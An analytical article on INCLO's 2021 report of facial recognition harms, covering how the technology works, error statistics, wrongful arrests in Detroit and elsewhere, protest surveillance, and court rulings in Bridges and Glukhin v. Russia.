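# Elizabeth Farries and INCLO's 2021 report on facial recognition harms

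## The report, its makers and the technology it describes

Facial recognition technology (FRT) is software that compares a face in an image with stored images to confirm or find out who a person is. In January 2021 the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations (INCLO, 2021) published *In Focus: Facial Recognition Tech Stories and Rights Harms from Around the World*, a 31-page collection of case studies from 13 of its member organisations. Most of the case studies concern police or other state agencies. The people INCLO quotes include Elizabeth Farries, a lawyer and academic at University College Dublin (UCD) who has directed the network's work on surveillance and helped write its later positions on the technology.

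INCLO had 15 members in 2021, each an independent rights group working mainly in its own country. The Egyptian and Indonesian members supplied no story for the report. The network had grown to 17 members by August 2025, when it sent the United Nations *Toxic Surveillance* (2025), a paper on counter-terrorism. *Eyes on the Watchers* (Cronin, Práxedes Saavedra Rionda and colleagues, 2025), a later set of principles on police use of FRT, lists the members' methods as litigation, legislative campaigning, public education and grassroots advocacy. Several of the 2021 stories therefore describe disputes in which the writers' own organisations were taking part.

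INCLO's *In Focus* (2021) followed a busy year for facial recognition technology (FRT). In June 2020 a policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, called for an immediate suspension of all uses of FRT. In July Clearview AI, which had built a searchable database of photographs scraped from social media, withdrew from Canada, and two Russian opposition figures complained to the European Court of Human Rights about cameras at a Moscow rally. In August the UK Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had used FRT unlawfully. INCLO presented the collection in a press release on 22 January 2021 as an argument for robust laws and open public debate. It held the online launch six days later, on International Data Protection Day.

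### Thirteen stories in four chapters

The chapters cover four rights in turn: freedom of expression, equality and non-discrimination, freedom of assembly and association, and privacy. Each opens with a short essay by one or two specialists from an INCLO member organisation. Olga Cronin of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wrote on expression, Gil Gan-Mor and Avner Pinchuck of the Association for Civil Rights in Israel on equality, Ádam Remport of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union on assembly, and Brenda McPhail of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association on privacy.

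Each story gives the place and date, then a summary of what happened, further details, the harm to rights and freedoms, and any legal or campaign action, with a quotation set apart from the text. The report's 93 end notes cite news articles more than any other kind of source. The report ends with a one-page conclusion that does not list recommendations.

| Chapter | Place | Member organisation and author | Subject, and stage in January 2021 |
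|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | Cardiff | Liberty (Hannah Couchman) | Police scans of a campaigner's face; court ruling against the police |
| Equality | Detroit | American Civil Liberties Union, ACLU (Ben Wizner) | Arrest after a false match; complaint to the city |
| Equality | West Bank | Association for Civil Rights in Israel, ACRI (Gil Gan-Mor) | Face checks on Palestinians at checkpoints; in use |
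| Equality | Johannesburg | Legal Resources Centre, LRC (Edwin Makwati) | Private camera network; operator denies that it enables FRT |
| Assembly | Moscow | Agora (Damir Gainutdinov) | Cameras at the entrance to a rally; complaint in Strasbourg |
| Assembly | Bogotá | Dejusticia (Daniel Ospina Celis) | Police helicopter over protests; requests for information |
| Privacy | Canada | Canadian Civil Liberties Association, CCLA (Brenda McPhail) | Covert police use of Clearview AI; regulator investigating |
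| Privacy | Buenos Aires | Centro de Estudios Legales y Sociales, CELS (Margarita Trovato) | Arrest on an expired warrant; system in use |
| Privacy | Dublin | ICCL (Olga Cronin) | Cameras for a children's hospital; planned |
| Privacy | Hungary | Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, HCLU (Ádam Remport) | Searches by the secret service; in limited use |
| Privacy | India | Human Rights Law Network, HRLN (Siddharth Seem) | National police system; out to tender |
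| Privacy | Australia | Human Rights Law Centre, HRLC (Kieran Pender) | Shared database of licence photographs; bill stalled |
| Privacy | Kenya | Kenya Human Rights Commission, KHRC (Martin Mavenjina) | Street and border cameras; in use |

The chapter headings only loosely match the harms. The Detroit and Buenos Aires stories both describe wrongful arrests, but one is in the equality chapter and the other in the privacy chapter. The Cardiff case is the only story in the expression chapter, although the court's findings concerned privacy, data protection and equality law. Cronin connects it to expression through Liberty's argument that the police left freedom of expression out of their assessment of the risks to people's rights, which data protection law requires.

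### Farries's part

An undated ICCL biography, *Elizabeth Farries, Information Rights Director*, lists her as director of ICCL's information rights programme and of INCLO's thematic area on surveillance and human rights. By then she was an assistant professor at UCD, with a background in litigation, intellectual property and human rights and a research interest in women's privacy online. She now directs the UCD Centre for Digital Policy, which lists her as a Senior Fellow of INCLO and a qualified barrister and solicitor in British Columbia. The journal Internet Policy Review describes her as a former director of a civil society organisation.

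The published documents do not show that Elizabeth Farries, the head of INCLO's surveillance area, ran its facial recognition report. INCLO names no coordinator or editor, and the acknowledgments thank only two people, the communications consultant Andreea Anca and the graphic designer Taryn McKay, for contributing to "concept, content and artwork". The launch announcement does not mention Farries, and neither her ICCL biography nor her UCD profile mentions the report.

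Farries's name appears twice in the report. In the Irish story, INCLO quotes her view that the state should not install face surveillance in hospitals at all, least of all with companies whose rights records are controversial. The credit line gives her university post but not her role at INCLO. An identical credit line appears under the quotation in the Argentine story, on the previous page. That quotation is already credited to the 2019 annual report of CELS, INCLO's Argentine member, so the second credit looks like a layout error and is not evidence that Farries worked on the Argentine case.

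Cronin's part is much easier to trace. She wrote the expression chapter and the Irish story, and she moderated the launch as policy officer for both ICCL and INCLO. She and Farries later worked together on a submission to the UN, which the UCD Centre for Digital Policy reported in 2022, and, with three others, on the 2025 principles.

### How facial recognition works

INCLO's 2021 report explains the technology briefly. A system locates a face in an image, works out its distinctive features and searches for them in a watchlist drawn from police mugshots. The report's stories involve a wider range of sources, including driving licences in Detroit and social media photographs in Canada. Cronin and colleagues give a fuller account in four steps, which they call a simplification.

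Police begin with a probe image, the picture of the person they want to identify. In the detection step, software finds any faces in the picture and returns the coordinates of a box around each. Alignment then scales and crops the face into a standard form, so that a face photographed at an angle or from a distance can be compared with a portrait. Representation turns the pixels into something a computer can compare, often a template of the face. In the matching step, the software compares that template with those in the reference database and gives each comparison a score.

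The score measures similarity, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a match. A lower threshold catches more of the people on the list but also flags more people who are not on it. A 2021 survey of biometric surveillance, written for the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament, describes a police test whose results depended heavily on the set-up. At Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018, German federal police tried three commercial products on 312 volunteers, who walked through the test area about 41,000 times. The products recognised them at average rates of 68.5%, 63.1% and 31.7%. Linking the three systems raised the rate to 84.9% but also produced more false positives (matches between images of two different people). In a second phase, the police replaced the studio-quality reference portraits with two to five stills per person from the station's video.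 Although the stills were of poorer quality, the two better products improved to 82.8% and 76.2%. The third did not improve. The Chaos Computer Club, a German digital rights group, called the tests unscientific, partly because so few people took part.

Errors can also come from the database. As far as the account goes, the system correctly identified the woman in the Buenos Aires story, but police detained her because nobody had removed a warrant in her name that had expired years earlier.

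The steps are the same for verification and identification. Verification is a one-to-one comparison, as when a phone checks its owner's face or an airport gate checks a traveller against a passport photograph. Identification is a one-to-many search for an unknown person among known ones, and its errors increase with the size of the database. Suppose a system wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of different faces. A phone makes only one comparison, so it would almost never let a stranger in. A search of the 1.5 million mugshots that Toronto's police held would produce about 15 false matches.

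Most of INCLO's stories are about identification. The West Bank checkpoints seem closer to verification, since Palestinians there scan an electronic identity card and the system compares their faces with stored photographs. A few practices are neither. For example, the Canadian company Cadillac Fairview used cameras in shopping centres to estimate visitors' age and gender without identifying them.

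Police use of facial recognition also differs in timing. In live use, software compares the faces in a video feed with a watchlist and alerts an officer within moments. South Wales Police used a live system that deleted the faces that matched nobody, and an officer reviewed any match before deciding whether to act. In retrospective use, police search a database with a photograph or a still from old footage and get back a list of candidates with scores. Cronin and colleagues point out that the person may not be in the database, that someone else may score higher if they are, and that the officer reading the list may pick the wrong face in any case. They treat a search that an officer makes on the spot with a photograph from a mobile device as a separate type.

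Definitions of "live" facial recognition differ. In *Facial recognition technology* (2019), the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) uses "live" for any comparison of camera footage with images in databases. Read literally, that definition would include the Detroit case, where police searched with a still from a shop's camera long after the theft. Under the 2025 definitions, that search was retrospective.

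### What the stories can show

Police forces respond to worries about error by saying that a match is only a lead, and that detectives still have to find evidence before they arrest anybody. INCLO's introduction cites FBI testimony to the US Congress that FRT "produces a potential investigative lead". INCLO does not dispute this claim directly, but the Detroit case bears on it. Officers there treated a match as if it were the result of an investigation, and Robert Williams spent 30 hours in detention. The false match became obvious during his interrogation.

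A compilation of cases is good for showing that a harm happens and how, since one well-documented arrest is enough to do both. The involvement of INCLO's members helps because lawyers on a case see papers that outsiders do not. Liberty represented the claimant in Cardiff, Agora represents the complainants from Moscow, and CELS assisted the woman in Buenos Aires. In Hungary, an inquiry from HCLU prompted the official investigation that produced the figures.

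The same involvement gives the authors a reason to choose bad cases, and they do not explain in the introduction how they chose them. The evidence also varies a good deal from story to story. Only four of the 13 (Cardiff, Detroit, Moscow and Buenos Aires) centre on particular people whom a system scanned or picked out. Five describe systems in use but include no individual case, and three concern plans that had not gone ahead. The last is Johannesburg, where the operator, Vumacam, said its cameras did not enable FRT.

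Measuring how often such harms occur would require counts of searches, matches and mistakes, which hardly any police force publishes. The Hungarian case comes closest to providing them, but its figures are uncertain. INCLO reports that the secret service used FRT 6,000 times in 2018, leading to 209 police requests for identification and four arrests. *Surveilled but not consulted*, an article on the report by INCLO's Hungarian member, HCLU, gives 6,000 as the number of matches. Greens/EFA also gives 6,000 matches, but with around 250 stops and a date of 2019. A reader cannot work out an error rate without knowing whether the 6,000 were searches or matches.

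The stories also cannot show whether the benefits of facial recognition outweigh the harm. Kenyan police credit their camera system with recovering more than 4,000 stolen vehicles. Mavenjina replies that reported crimes in Nairobi rose about 10%, from 6,732 in 2014 to 7,434 in 2017. Neither figure isolates the effect of facial recognition. The police system also reads number plates, which seems the likelier way to find a car, and crime might have risen faster without the cameras. HCLU grants that facial recognition may benefit law enforcement and national security, and asks for a precise law to govern it.

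### Launch and first reception

Tamás Molnár of FRA was due to open the launch on 28 January. According to INCLO's programme, the other speakers were McPhail, Makwati, Gan-Mor, Seem and Nathan Wessler of the ACLU. All five worked for INCLO member organisations, and four had written parts of the report. The programme included no police force or supplier. FRA's notice, which the German civil liberties group Aktion Freiheit statt Angst reproduced in *Facial Recognition and E-Border Management* (2021), confirms that the launch took place and that FRA presented the findings of its own paper there.

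The response to the report was mostly redistribution. CELS reposted the press release. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe and is not an INCLO member, reprinted the introduction without comment, and an online library on policing and human rights added a catalogue entry for INCLO's *In Focus*. No press coverage, outside review or published criticism of the report has come to light, though academic citations are harder to rule out. The 2025 principles reached the trade press through Biometric Update, where Cronin and colleagues write that their project builds on the 2021 stories. This is good evidence of the report's place in INCLO's own work, but little evidence of its effect on anyone else.

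## Wrongful identification and discrimination

In the equality chapter of INCLO's report, Gan-Mor and Pinchuck suggest that algorithmic failures may be the main cause of discrimination by facial recognition. Only one of the chapter's three stories clearly involves such a failure. In Detroit, police arrested Robert Williams after software picked out the wrong man, and better software might have spared him. In the West Bank, Palestinians have to face the cameras and settlers do not, which would remain true even if the software never made a mistake. In Johannesburg, the operator denies using facial recognition at all. The privacy chapter adds the case of a woman in Buenos Aires whom police detained on an expired warrant after an apparently correct match, so better software would not have helped her.

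### A false match in Detroit

In October 2018 somebody stole five watches, worth $3,800, from a Shinola shop in Detroit. More than a year later police arrested Williams at his home, in front of his wife and two daughters, and held him for 30 hours. INCLO's account goes almost straight from a grainy still of the thief to the arrest. *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the ACLU's summary of the lawsuit in which it represented him, describes the steps in between, most of which were human decisions.

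Detroit officers sent the still to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned an expired driving licence photograph of Williams as a possible match. The officers put the photograph in a lineup and showed it to a loss-prevention contractor, who had not been in the shop that day and knew the thief only from the same poor footage. A detective then applied for an arrest warrant and, according to the ACLU, left out the facts that would have shown the magistrate how unreliable the search and the lineup were.

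The search was also less conclusive than the word "match" implies. Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #92 Eyes on the Watchers* (2025) records Cronin's description of the police's own lead report at a conference session. According to that report, one algorithm ranked Williams ninth among its candidates, a second returned 243 candidates who did not include him, and a third returned no candidates.

Williams sued in April 2021. The city settled in June 2024, agreeing to pay him $300,000 and change how its police use the technology (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*).

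### An expired warrant in Buenos Aires

In 2019, a camera identified a woman in Buenos Aires who was the subject of a 2006 court order. The court had issued the order because she failed to testify as a witness, although nobody had properly told her that she had to.

Her case would presumably not be among the 141 false positives in the city's own figures for 2019, since the camera had the right face. INCLO's *Written Submission for Thematic Report by United Nations Special Rapporteur*, which dates from November 2025 or later, cites that number alongside 1,648 detentions. The official error rate was therefore roughly 8 or 9% of the people concerned, depending on whether the 1,648 include the 141, and probably leaves out cases like hers.

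Outdated records also caused problems in London. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's ten trials of live facial recognition. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019) describes people whom the system flagged for serious offences that the justice system had already dealt with. Officers arrested them for lesser matters that would probably not have put them on the watchlist.

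The problems with the Buenos Aires database went far beyond one old warrant. The city had said it was looking for about 30,000 fugitives, but a trial court found in September 2022 that officials had extracted biometric data nearly 10 million times. By one estimate, the data concerned at least seven million people, including journalists and politicians. An expert report found about 15,459 people in the system who were not in the national database of wanted persons. The court ruled the system unconstitutional, and the city had to suspend it.

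INCLO's submission describes the system as still suspended and the warrant database as still out of date. The city's Ombudsman had asked the Supreme Court to correct wrong and missing identity numbers, without result. The city's public prosecutor announced in 2025 that it had bought Clearview AI's software for nearly $30,000. The software runs on images from case files, not live cameras, and INCLO believes the 2022 ruling does not cover it.

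### Unequal use in the West Bank, and a doubtful case in Johannesburg

Palestinians who want a permit to enter Israel must give a photograph and fingerprints at an Israeli military office. Checkpoints have used these photographs for facial recognition since 2018. By August 2019 the database included 450,000 people, about one in six of the 2.7 million Palestinians in the West Bank. Settlers and other Israeli commuters cross without a scan. INCLO reports no false match at a checkpoint, but the complaint of discrimination does not depend on one.

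Part of this inequality comes from the permit system and would remain without the cameras. Some permit holders may even welcome them, because face recognition gets Palestinians through checkpoints quickly, according to the headline of an NPR report that INCLO cites. The technology adds a large collection of faces that the authorities could use for other purposes, taken from people who can hardly refuse if they work in Israel.

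INCLO also reports that the checkpoint software came from AnyVision, an Israeli company in which Microsoft had invested. After media reports that AnyVision was carrying out mass surveillance in the West Bank, Microsoft hired Eric Holder, a former US Attorney General, to investigate. The audit did not substantiate any breach of Microsoft's ethical principles, and it found that AnyVision's technology had never powered the alleged mass surveillance programme. Microsoft still withdrew its investment in March 2020.

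The audit is evidence against covert tracking with this company's product. It does not change the fact that checkpoint scans are unequal, and it cannot rule out tracking with other software. ACRI asked the Israeli army about its use of FRT, but the army refused to answer on security grounds. ACRI challenged the refusal in court in September 2020.

The Johannesburg story is weaker. Vumacam, a private company, was installing 15,000 cameras across the city and selling access to security firms. Makwati writes that the cameras have "in-built bias problems" against people of colour and women. But if Vumacam is right to deny that they use facial recognition, research on face matching has little bearing on them.

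Johannesburg should not count as a case of wrongful identification by FRT, though the story can still support a privacy complaint. Vumacam's cameras read number plates, and campaigners argue that South African data protection law requires the company to get drivers' consent for this. Vumacam disagrees. Software also looks for objects and behaviour that seem suspicious, to alert private guards. Those alerts might unfairly target Black residents, but Makwati gives no test results and no example of this happening.

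### What the error figures measure

In its introduction, INCLO claims that police systems are more likely to misidentify women and people of colour than white men. It cites *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which tested whether three commercial programs labelled faces correctly as male or female, not whether they could identify people. The report's equality chapter describes this test accurately, reporting that the programs were wrong in more than 20% of cases for dark-skinned women and less than 1% for light-skinned men. This is good evidence that companies were selling face software that worked much worse for some people, but labelling a woman as a man is a different error from mistaking her for another person. INCLO's later submission to the UN still cites the study for errors in police systems.

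The better source is the 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which INCLO also summarises. NIST measured false positives in face matching, the kind of error that led to Williams's arrest. Rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were also higher for women than for men, and higher for children and the elderly.

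Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that most algorithms NIST has tested showed bias, but that the top-ranked ones have very small differences between groups in the latest benchmarks. INCLO's general claim is therefore out of date for the best software, though it may well hold for a product that a police force bought years ago. Software with similar error rates across groups can also still make frequent errors.

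INCLO illustrates the bias with an "error rate" of 81% for the Metropolitan Police. This figure does not compare groups at all. It comes from Fussey and Murray, who analysed 42 alerts:

| What happened to the alert | Number |
|---|---|
| Officers judged it not credible | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| Identity check showed the match was wrong | 14 |
| Identity check showed the match was right | 8 |

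Only eight of the 42 alerts (19%) were verifiably correct. The remaining 81% includes four people whose identity nobody established. Of the 22 people whom officers checked, 64% were the wrong person. Both error figures are shares of alerts, and they do not mean that the system misidentified anything near 81% of the faces it scanned.

INCLO writes that the Detroit police department admitted to a 96% error rate. The figure comes from a remark by the police chief, James Craig, at a public meeting in June 2020, not from a measurement. Vice quotes the remark with its condition, that police would fail to solve "95-97 percent" of cases if they relied on the software alone, which Craig said was against policy. DataWorks Plus, the supplier, told Vice that it keeps no statistics on accuracy in real use. It is also unclear what Craig counted as a misidentification. A search that returns 243 candidates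 for one thief is wrong about at least 242 of them, even when it works as designed.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a fairly accurate algorithm can produce the London result. In a hypothetical example, a live system scans 50,000 passers-by, 10 of whom are on the watchlist. It detects 80% of those 10, giving 8 true alerts, and raises a false alarm for one in every 1,000 of the other 49,990, giving about 50 false alerts. About 86% of the 58 alerts are wrong, although 99.9% of the people who are not on the list pass without one.

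The share of wrong alerts depends on the crowd as much as on the software:

| Wanted people among 50,000 | False alarms per 1,000 others | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8 | 50 | 86% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 8 | 5 | 38% |
| 100 | 1 | 80 | 50 | 38% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 100% |

Making the software ten times less prone to false alarms has the same effect on this share as scanning a crowd with ten times as many wanted people in it, but only the better software reduces the number of innocent people stopped.

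When error rates differ between groups, people in the groups with higher rates are more likely to be wrongly flagged. Suppose a fifth of the 50,000 passers-by belong to a group with three false alerts per 1,000 people, while everyone else has one per 1,000. That group would get about 30 false alerts and everyone else about 40, so a fifth of the passers-by would receive 43% of the false alerts.

### Wrongful arrests reported since 2021

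When INCLO published its report, Robert Williams's arrest was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest based on facial recognition in the United States. By April 2026 the ACLU knew of 14. Yu and Wessler list them by name in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. The fourteenth person is Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother from Oklahoma. Somebody had impersonated bank customers in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with her name.

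The first county's police knew that the name came from facial recognition, but the investigator told two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. This made an uncertain software match from an unknown sender sound like a witness's identification. Detectives compared the photographs, thought the faces looked similar and obtained warrants. She spent six months in jail in 2021.

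Several other cases reached the courts or the news in 2026:

- Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida, sued in June over an arrest in 2024. Police accused him of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, and he was more than 300 miles away at the time.
- Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent about six months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, obtained a warrant. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports her $10 million lawsuit.
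- Jason Killinger sued over an arrest in Reno, Nevada. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the complaint quotes the arresting officer's testimony from January that the match required corroboration and had none.
- Alain Vizcay Osorio, who is not on the ACLU's April list, went to jail in Kentucky over a fraudulent cheque. In November a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective proceed, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. The detective denies wrongdoing.

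The true number of cases is certainly higher than 14, because most defendants never find out that police used facial recognition. Miami's police ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests, according to the AI Incident Database's summary of a Washington Post investigation. Fewer than 7% of defendants learned that police had used the technology. Such records are not enough to calculate a national error rate, and 14 cases over several years are compatible with a low one.

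The race of the people arrested suggests that the algorithms are biased, but there are other possible explanations. When Porcha Woodruff sued Detroit over her arrest in 2023, the six people known to have reported being wrongly accused because of facial recognition in the United States were all Black. Most of those on the 2026 list are too, though Dillon is white. NIST's 2019 results would lead one to expect this pattern, but it would also appear with an unbiased algorithm if police ran more searches for Black suspects or searched a database with more Black faces.

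Brazil uses live systems much more heavily. According to INCLO's submission, São Paulo's had led to the arrest of 2,000 fugitives by October 2025, a benefit to weigh against the errors. CESeC, a research centre, counted 24 misidentifications across the country from 2019 to April 2025, and three quarters of the people whose race it knew were Black. In one case, police held an 80-year-old Black man for more than ten hours because the system had matched him to a white man wanted for rape. The authorities keep no record when police take someone to a station and let them go, so CESeC's count is also a minimum.

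### Whether better software and human checks are enough

Police forces rarely defend these arrests and instead blame the detectives. Craig apologised to Williams and called the case "shoddy investigative work". The department told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that it had since written a facial recognition policy with three independent sign-offs. On this view, algorithms will improve, and trained people will catch the remaining mistakes.

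Human review does seem to catch some errors. In London, officers rejected 16 of the 42 alerts before stopping anyone. If all 16 were wrong, the officers caught just over half of the 30 false alerts whose outcome is known. The ACLU (2024) told the US government that human review often makes errors worse because people tend to trust a computer's output. That claim seems too strong for live use, although 14 people in London still had to prove who they were.

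The American cases support the ACLU better because of how the police checked the matches. Face search software looks for similar faces, so the innocent people it returns tend to resemble the suspect. Asking a witness or a detective whether the two faces look alike mostly repeats the software's test. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests in which a lineup went wrong in this way. In Dillon's case, two witnesses picked out his photograph, and the police cite this in their defence. A better algorithm might make the problem worse in one respect, since the innocent people it still returned would be the closest lookalikes.

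Checks that did not involve the face would have worked much better. The ACLU's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that police had searched number plate records indicating that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county, and left this out of the warrant application. Woodruff was eight months pregnant. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Asking Kimberlee Williams where she was would have been enough in her case.

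The police are right that ordinary detective work would have prevented most of these arrests, but a policy requiring it does not ensure that officers do it. Craig was already citing a policy against relying on the software alone in June 2020, yet Detroit police arrested Woodruff in February 2023. The Florence, Kentucky, police department treated matches as leads only, according to Osorio's complaint.

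Detroit's settlement is stricter, according to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024). Police may not hold a lineup based only on a face match, or apply for a warrant based only on a match and a lineup. Detectives must document independent evidence and get two supervisors to sign. Analysts must record the quality of the picture and how many other photographs of the same person were in the database but did not come up. This last check is useful because a search that identifies the right person should usually return more than one photograph of them. The city must also audit every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

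The ACLU's April 2026 list includes no Detroit arrest later than Woodruff's. That is encouraging, but it is early to credit the settlement, because more recent arrests may not be listed yet. Kimberlee Williams's arrest took almost five years to appear on the list.

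## Surveillance of protesters and the loss of anonymity

Better software would prevent some wrongful arrests, but Brenda McPhail argues in the privacy chapter of INCLO's report that it would make facial recognition more dangerous. Her argument has five steps:

1. People speak, meet and protest more freely when the authorities do not know who they are.
2. Strangers in a public place can see a person's face but usually cannot put a name to it, so a crowd gives its members some anonymity.
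3. Accurate facial recognition can name those people automatically, without their cooperation.
4. If the authorities use it that way, people lose their anonymity, and some will stop speaking, meeting or protesting.
5. The more reliably the software identifies people, the fewer of them stay anonymous, so greater accuracy makes this harm worse.

McPhail describes privacy as a "gatekeeper" for other rights and as a public good, because losing it also makes it easier to sort people into groups and treat them unequally. Cronin and colleagues repeat the argument in their 2025 principles. The same text appears online in INCLO's *Policing FRT*, which states that the risks to rights would multiply even if police systems were always right.

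That seems too strong, because software can become more accurate in two ways. It can miss fewer of the people being searched for, which reduces anonymity. A protester would be safer with the worst product in the Berlin station test than with its rivals. Software can also raise fewer false alarms, which doesn't identify anyone new and protects people like Robert Williams from being misidentified. McPhail's argument shows that accuracy is not enough to make the technology acceptable, but it doesn't show that accurate systems do more harm overall.

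The argument also depends on whom the police are looking for. A system that made no errors and checked faces only against a list of 800 wanted people would not identify anyone else in the crowd.

### What police could already do

A commentator in UK Police Law Blog's *Let's face it* asks why a computer should be worse than many officers with perfect memories looking out for the same 800 people. Police already watch crowds, film them and remember faces. South Wales Police typically put only 400 to 800 people on a watchlist.

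In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal accepted that police may observe and photograph people in public, but it did not accept that live facial recognition was comparable. The technology was new and automated, and it processed data that the law treats as sensitive from large numbers of people who were of no interest to the police. The South Wales system could scan 50 faces a second, which no group of officers could do.

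INCLO adds, correctly, that even a search for one person at a protest can mean processing the face of everyone there. However, the police do not learn who attended if no human sees the scan and the data is deleted automatically, as in South Wales. A stronger objection is that a narrow watchlist can easily become a wide one. The South Wales limit of 2,000 images came from the technology and the supplier's contract, not from any legal principle. The force also kept the ordinary camera footage for 31 days, so it could still have searched for faces after deleting the original face data. People in the crowd have no practical way to check how the police use the watchlist or the footage.

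### Cardiff and the Bridges judgment

South Wales Police scanned about 500,000 faces on some 50 occasions. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the scanning on two of those occasions. On 21 December 2017 a police van scanned shoppers on Queen Street in Cardiff against three lists totalling 919 entries. Eight of the ten possible matches were correct, and they led to two arrests. Bridges said he had passed within three metres of the van without seeing a sign.

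On 27 March 2018 the cameras faced the entrance to a defence exhibition, where Bridges was protesting. People involved in earlier protests there had caused criminal damage and made two hoax bomb calls. The system raised one alert, correctly identifying a woman with a suspended sentence for a false bomb report at the previous year's event. Officers told the commander and took no further action.

The facial recognition at this protest was accurate, and the police had a good reason to look for that woman. Their list also included the five other people they had arrested at the exhibition the year before, though one of the six had no conviction. An arrest without a conviction could therefore be enough for the police to look for someone at the next demonstration.

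The Divisional Court rejected Bridges's whole claim in September 2019. He appealed on five grounds, and the Court of Appeal unanimously upheld three of them:

| Ground | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for interfering with privacy | Succeeded | Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras |
| Proportionality | Failed | The potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor |
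| Data protection impact assessment | Succeeded | The police had wrongly assumed that they were not infringing the right to privacy |
| Policy document on sensitive data | Failed | The two deployments came before the 2018 Act, so the lower court did not need to decide |
| Equality duty | Succeeded | The police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased |

The judgment did not prohibit facial recognition. By the time of the appeal, both sides agreed that the police had the power to use it, and clearer rules could meet the judges' objections. For example, one watchlist category covered people the police wanted intelligence about, which could mean almost anybody. The judges also called automatic deletion crucial and hoped that the rules would require it.

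The court also did not rule on free expression or assembly. Bridges had originally claimed a breach of both rights, but he dropped that part of the case. The judges treated Liberty's complaint about the police assessment as outside the ground of appeal and faulted the assessment for other reasons, though INCLO's chapter on expression could give the impression that they agreed with the complaint.

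Bridges's lawyers also wanted the court to weigh the effect on everyone the cameras had scanned. The judges replied that a negligible effect on each person does not gain weight because many people experience it, and that this was "not a question of simple multiplication". They did not need to decide the point, since the police had already lost on the legal basis, and they left room for a different approach to a general policy. McPhail's concern differs from a sum of small intrusions, because if enough people avoid a protest, those who still want to go lose something too, even if no camera ever scans them.

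South Wales Police did not appeal, and they resumed live use in 2022 under revised policies. Cronin and colleagues also list the force as using searches that officers start from a mobile device. In London, the Metropolitan Police reported scanning more than three million faces with live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, with 962 arrests and ten false alerts. That is about six times as many faces as in the whole South Wales trial, with roughly one false alert for every 300,000.

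The London figures weaken objections to facial recognition that rest mainly on its mistakes. They are consistent with McPhail's worry that police will scan more people as the software improves, though political support and cheaper equipment could also explain the growth in scanning. The arrests are a benefit, but the figures do not show how many police would have made without the cameras.

### Moscow

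At least 20,000 people attended an authorised rally in Moscow on 29 September 2019 in support of people arrested over earlier protests. To get in, they had to walk through metal detectors with cameras at eye level. Meduza's *Claim filed against Russia at European Court of Human Rights* (2020) reports that the activist Alena Popova and the politician Vladimir Milov called the rally the first mass event in Russia with this kind of surveillance.

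Popova and Milov asked a Moscow court to ban facial recognition at protests. The court ruled in March 2020 that the city's system did not violate privacy. By then the system had more than 105,000 cameras, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Court Rules in Favor of Facial Recognition Over Privacy Claims* (2020). The two then complained to the European Court of Human Rights. Their lawyer, Kirill Koroteyev, who later helped write INCLO's 2025 principles, told Human Rights Watch that the case would be the European court's first on facial recognition as mass surveillance (*Moscow's Use of Facial Recognition Technology Challenged*, 2020).

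There is no known ruling on their complaint. Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights on 16 September 2022, but the court can still decide cases about earlier events. INCLO does not report that police identified or punished anyone because of the cameras at the rally, so its Moscow account is evidence of mass collection but not of its consequences.

Another Moscow case is much better evidence of the consequences. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. Police found pictures of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel and identified him in less than two days. They arrested him at an underground station a week after his protest. A court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for not giving notice of a solo demonstration with a "quickly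 (de)assembled object".

In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the judges of the European Court of Human Rights had no direct proof that police had used facial recognition. Russian law did not require officers to record its use or tell the person concerned. Glukhin said the police had told him the underground cameras identified him. The judges accepted that police had used the technology to identify and find him, because they had named him so quickly and the government offered no other explanation and cited the decree on the underground's cameras as a legal basis.

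The judges unanimously found violations of Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. Only the privacy finding depended on facial recognition; the free expression finding concerned his arrest and conviction for a peaceful protest. The judges required a high level of justification for using the technology, and the highest for using it live. The Russian government could not meet that standard for such a minor offence. The court ordered Russia to pay him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs.

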